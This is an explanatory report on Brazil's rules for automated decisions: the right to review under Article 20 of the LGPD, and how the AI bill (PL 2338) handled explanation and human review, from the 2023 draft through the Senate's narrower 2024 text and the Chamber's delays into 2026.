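The ANPD can give the right some content without requiring a human reviewer. For instance, it could tell controllers that rerunning the same model on the same data does not count as a review, or that they must consider new information from the person affected. Requiring all controllers to use human reviewers would be riskier, because the vetoed paragraph was the one that expressly told the ANPD to regulate human review. Companies would argue that a regulator cannot use a resolution to restore what the president vetoed from a statute. Congress can restore the requirement by law, and it has taken up the question again in the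 AI bill.

The ANPD's slow pace also lends some weight to the startups' 2019 complaint. If the third paragraph had survived, companies would have owed people a human review from September 2020, with the allowance for small firms depending on ANPD rules. The authority might have written those rules sooner if the law had required it to, but almost six years after that date it still listed Article 20 among the provisions that needed regulation.

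## How did these rights pass into Brazil's AI bill?

The AI bill would bring back human review, but for fewer decisions than its drafters proposed. The Commission of Jurists proposed letting anyone significantly affected by an AI system request human review. In December 2024 the Senate limited human review, along with the rights to explanation and review, to systems the bill classes as high-risk. Credit scoring, where these rights began in Brazil, is not on the Senate's high-risk list. The bill is still before the Chamber of Deputies and has not become law.

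### The commission and its rapporteur

In September 2021 the Chamber passed an AI bill that consisted mostly of general principles. Rodrigo Pacheco, who had let his party's senators vote as they liked on the 2019 veto, was by then president of the Senate. In February 2022 he set up the Commission of Jurists to help the Senate write a replacement for that bill and two others. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who had edited a book on the LGPD with Mendes, chaired the commission. At its international seminar, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva said critics had good reason to find the Chamber's bill vague and hard to apply to actual cases.

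Mendes was the commission's rapporteur and coordinated the drafting. The commission had 18 members, including Juliano Maranhão and Danilo Doneda. Doneda died days before it delivered its report. The commission heard more than 50 experts and received over 100 written submissions. Five subgroups then drafted the chapters, including one on rights and governance, and Mendes thanked five other members for coordinating the subgroups. When she presented the report on 1 December 2022, she said that the members had agreed on it unanimously and that it was a collective report, not hers, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). It would therefore be wrong to treat any single article of the draft as her own position.

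The explanatory statement that opens Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) mentions neither Article 20 nor the 2019 veto. It cites the LGPD only as an example of a law written with wide public participation. But the commission departed from Article 20 on a central point. Article 20 covers only fully automated decisions, while the commission wanted due process for anyone whose rights are affected by a "totally or partially" automated decision. A loan applicant would therefore be protected even if a loan officer had signed off on whatever the system recommended.

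### The 2023 bill and Article 20

Pacheco introduced the commission's draft in 2023 as Bill 2338, which is available in English as Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*. Unlike Article 20, the 2023 bill also applies where a human takes part in the decision. It covers anyone affected by an AI system, including by its recommendations and forecasts, so it would apply to a credit score that a bank employee consults. The bill is narrower in that it covers only software that meets its definition of AI, while Article 20 also covers a simple automatic rule.

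Article 7 of the bill gives people a right to prior information, which they must receive before they sign a contract or use a system, without having to ask. They must be told that the process is automated, what kinds of decision the system makes, what part humans play, which categories of personal data it uses, and how accurate it is. This would help people who don't know that a machine decided their case. The timing suits customers better than job applicants, because applicants neither sign a contract for the software that screens them nor use it.

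**Explanation.** Article 8 repeats the "criteria and procedures" of Article 20 and adds the main factors behind the particular decision. The explanation must also cover:

- the system's logic and the expected consequences for the person;
- how much the system contributed to the decision;
- the data used, their source and, where appropriate, the weight given to each criterion in the person's case;
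- how to challenge the decision and ask for human intervention.

The person can ask for an explanation whatever the system's risk level and however minor the decision. The explanation must be free, understandable and provided within 15 days, which can be extended once by another 15 if the case is complex. Article 8 makes no exception for trade secrets.

In the hypothetical loan case, the lender would have to name the address as the main factor and list the data it used, so the applicant could see that their income was missing. That answers the first of the three questions in the definition Mendes and Mattiuzzo adopted. Article 8 doesn't expressly require the lender to work out what the decision would have been with verified income.

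Under Article 9 of the bill, people can contest a result and request its review only if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. Article 20 of the data protection law has no such threshold. However, the bill lists some of the grounds for a challenge: unsuitable data, unreliable methods, and inferences that do not adequately consider a person's individual characteristics. This last ground would suit the loan applicant, whose lender may have had correct data and a sound model. It closely resembles what Mendes and Mattiuzzo call discrimination by generalisation, although that does not show that Mendes drafted it.

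**Human participation.** Article 10 uses the same threshold and lets the person request human intervention or review. The operator (the company or public body that uses the system) is excused only if this proves "impossible". The exception is narrow, because a review can be expensive and still be possible. An excused operator must still repair any damage and reconsider the decision by other effective means, taking account of the person's arguments, so it could not simply rerun the same model on the same data.

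Human review is conditional under Article 10 of the 2023 bill. Article 11 goes further for decisions that are hard to reverse or may endanger someone's life or physical safety. In those cases, a human must be significantly involved and make the final decision, whether or not anyone asks.

### Mendes's own explanation

Mendes defended this design in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023), a short article with Beatriz Kira of the University of Sussex. They describe the bill as combining a risk-based approach, which gives companies heavier duties for more dangerous uses of AI, with a rights-based approach, which gives affected people claims they can take to a court or an authority. In the bill, basic rights to information apply to every interaction with AI, and the rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention apply when the effects are serious. Mendes and Kira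 call the aim "informational due process", meaning a fair chance to defend oneself against an automated decision. The commission had used the same term a year earlier.

They connect the need for regulation to Brazil's inequality, and report that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were black. Mendes had similarly argued at the commission's seminar in June 2022 that inequality and structural racism can make the risks of AI worse. The arrest figure is striking even in a country where more than half the population is black or of mixed race. It is better evidence for restricting facial recognition than for a right to explanation, which a person could use only after being arrested.

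Mendes and Kira also present individual rights as a notable difference between the Brazilian bill and the EU's AI Act. That difference has since narrowed, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The Act doesn't add a general right to human review, though the GDPR gives Europeans a right to it in some cases.

In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a version of the bill without the chapters on rights and governance or the duty to assess a system's impact. Mendes and Kira called this version a setback. They hoped that Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, would write a text that specified more clearly how people could exercise their rights. Their article appeared a year before the Senate voted, so it does not give Mendes's view of the narrower text the Senate passed.

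### What the Senate kept and what it narrowed

The Senate passed Gomes's version on 10 December 2024, five days after its AI committee had approved it. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) analysed the committee's text in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. They wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that supported the bill. Its co-director, Bruno Bioni, had sat on the Commission of Jurists.

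The Senate kept the rights chapter but split it in two. Everyone affected by an AI system still has the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. Only people affected by a high-risk system have the rights to explanation, review and human review.

| | Article 20 of the LGPD | 2023 bill | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must software decide alone? | Yes | No | No, but some uses count as high-risk only if the system is decisive |
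| Prior information | None | Detailed, for any AI system | That the interaction is automated, for any AI system |
| Who can get an explanation | Anyone whose interests the decision affects | Anyone affected by an AI system | People affected by a high-risk system |
| Deadline for explanation | None in the article | 15 days, extendable once | A reasonable time; the authority sets the details |
| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | None in Article 8 | Yes |
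| Who can request a review | Anyone whose interests the decision affects | People significantly affected | People affected by a high-risk system |
| Human review | Not required | On request, for significant effects, unless impossible | For high-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |

The Senate's text makes the right to human review depend on the context, the risk and the state of technology, whereas the 2023 bill excused an operator only when review was impossible. This change gives a company more room to argue that it owes something less than human review. The company must still take "effective and proportional measures", but a machine might carry out some of these.

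The full set of rights now depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk. High-risk uses include hiring, dismissal, the management of workers and access to essential services, so a job candidate rejected by software would keep all of these rights. Article 17 of the 2023 bill also listed credit scoring. Zanatta and Rielli's list of high-risk uses does not include it, and Idec (2024) had objected to the same gap in an earlier Senate draft in May. The hypothetical loan applicant would learn that the lender used AI, but would have to rely on Article 20 and the older credit rules for an explanation or a review. A lawyer could argue that a loan is an essential service, though the removal of the separate entry for credit weakens that argument. The authority may add high-risk uses later.

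Brasil de Fato reported that negotiators also weakened protections for workers by removing most of the rules in Article 58, including one that guaranteed human review of automated decisions affecting them. Zanatta and Rielli say that Gomes cut worker protections at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. Workers managed by a high-risk system would still have the general right to human review, subject to that right's conditions. Data Privacy Brasil acknowledged the setbacks for workers in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), but supported the bill's text as a balance between rights and innovation.

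The Senate made the bill stricter in at least one area. The 2023 bill classified software for predicting reoffending as high-risk, while the Senate's text prohibits assessing people's traits or past behaviour for that purpose. A tool like COMPAS, which American judges used in the Loomis case, would probably be illegal under that text.

### The objections

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within an American law firm, sent detailed comments on the 2023 bill. The firm and more than 85 companies fund CIPL. The think tank supported the bill's risk-based approach and the general aim of explaining decisions, but wanted many of the rights narrowed or clarified.

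CIPL criticized some of the bill's terms as vague, asking who counts as a person "affected" by an AI system, what a "decision" is, and when an impact is "significant". The Senate partly addressed this by defining relevant legal effects as negative legal consequences for fundamental rights and freedoms, but the terms "proportional measures" and "state of the art" create new uncertainty. CIPL also wanted companies to be able to show that a use listed as high-risk was not risky in their particular case. Mendes had already explained in December 2022 that the commission wanted a fixed list because companies and the public need to know what is high-risk. CIPL's proposal would make the law more flexible but less predictable, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about vagueness.

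CIPL's main concern about cost was the number of systems and requests. It argued that requiring explanations for every AI system would burden companies without helping users much, and that the bill should require them only for higher-risk systems. The commission replied in its explanatory statement that protecting rights and encouraging economic activity are compatible, and that duties should grow with a system's effects. Neither side estimated the cost. CIPL also feared that Article 10 would require human review of low-risk profiling, but the article covers only profiles that have relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person.

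The Senate adopted much the same solution CIPL proposed. It saves companies work, but it makes the rights depend on the type of system rather than the effect on the person. Losing a loan can affect someone severely even if the law does not class credit scoring as high-risk.

CIPL was also worried about overlap with the LGPD, and asked how the new right to explanation would relate to Article 20 of that law and which law would prevail in a conflict. Article 5 of the 2023 bill expressly preserved data protection rights, and CIPL accepted that this seemed to leave the LGPD intact. However, Article 20 protects trade secrets, and Article 8 of the bill did not. The Senate removed this mismatch by adding an exception for secrets, as business groups had wanted. In written submissions to the commission, the banking federation Febraban had insisted on full respect for business secrets, while Idec had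 argued that companies should not be able to use secrecy to block transparency.

The technical objection is that some models are too complex to explain. CIPL wrote that it may not always be possible to describe a system's logic, and that listing every parameter would not help an ordinary person. Lapin, a civil society group, had partly answered this objection by telling the commission that a system can be intelligible without a detailed account of its algorithms, and that too much information can be useless or even harmful. Article 8 is compatible with that view because it requires the main factors, not every parameter. The commission also proposed that operators of high-risk systems take technical measures to make results explainable. Idec wanted a stricter rule and told the commission that companies should not use unexplainable AI where the risk is moderate. The Senate's reference to the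 state of the art is closer to CIPL's position, and could benefit a company that chooses a model nobody can explain.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal. A special committee held public hearings that year and began a series of regional and international seminars in October. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied the hearings. The Chamber's rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who spoke against the veto of human review in 2019.

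In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). An agreement would save time, because the bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. By mid-July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*). No vote had been reported by early December.

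Even if both houses agree on human review, a president could veto it again.

Deputies are also considering a separate bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, which provides for human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Because borrowers are consumers, the bill might cover the credit decisions that the Senate left off its high-risk list.
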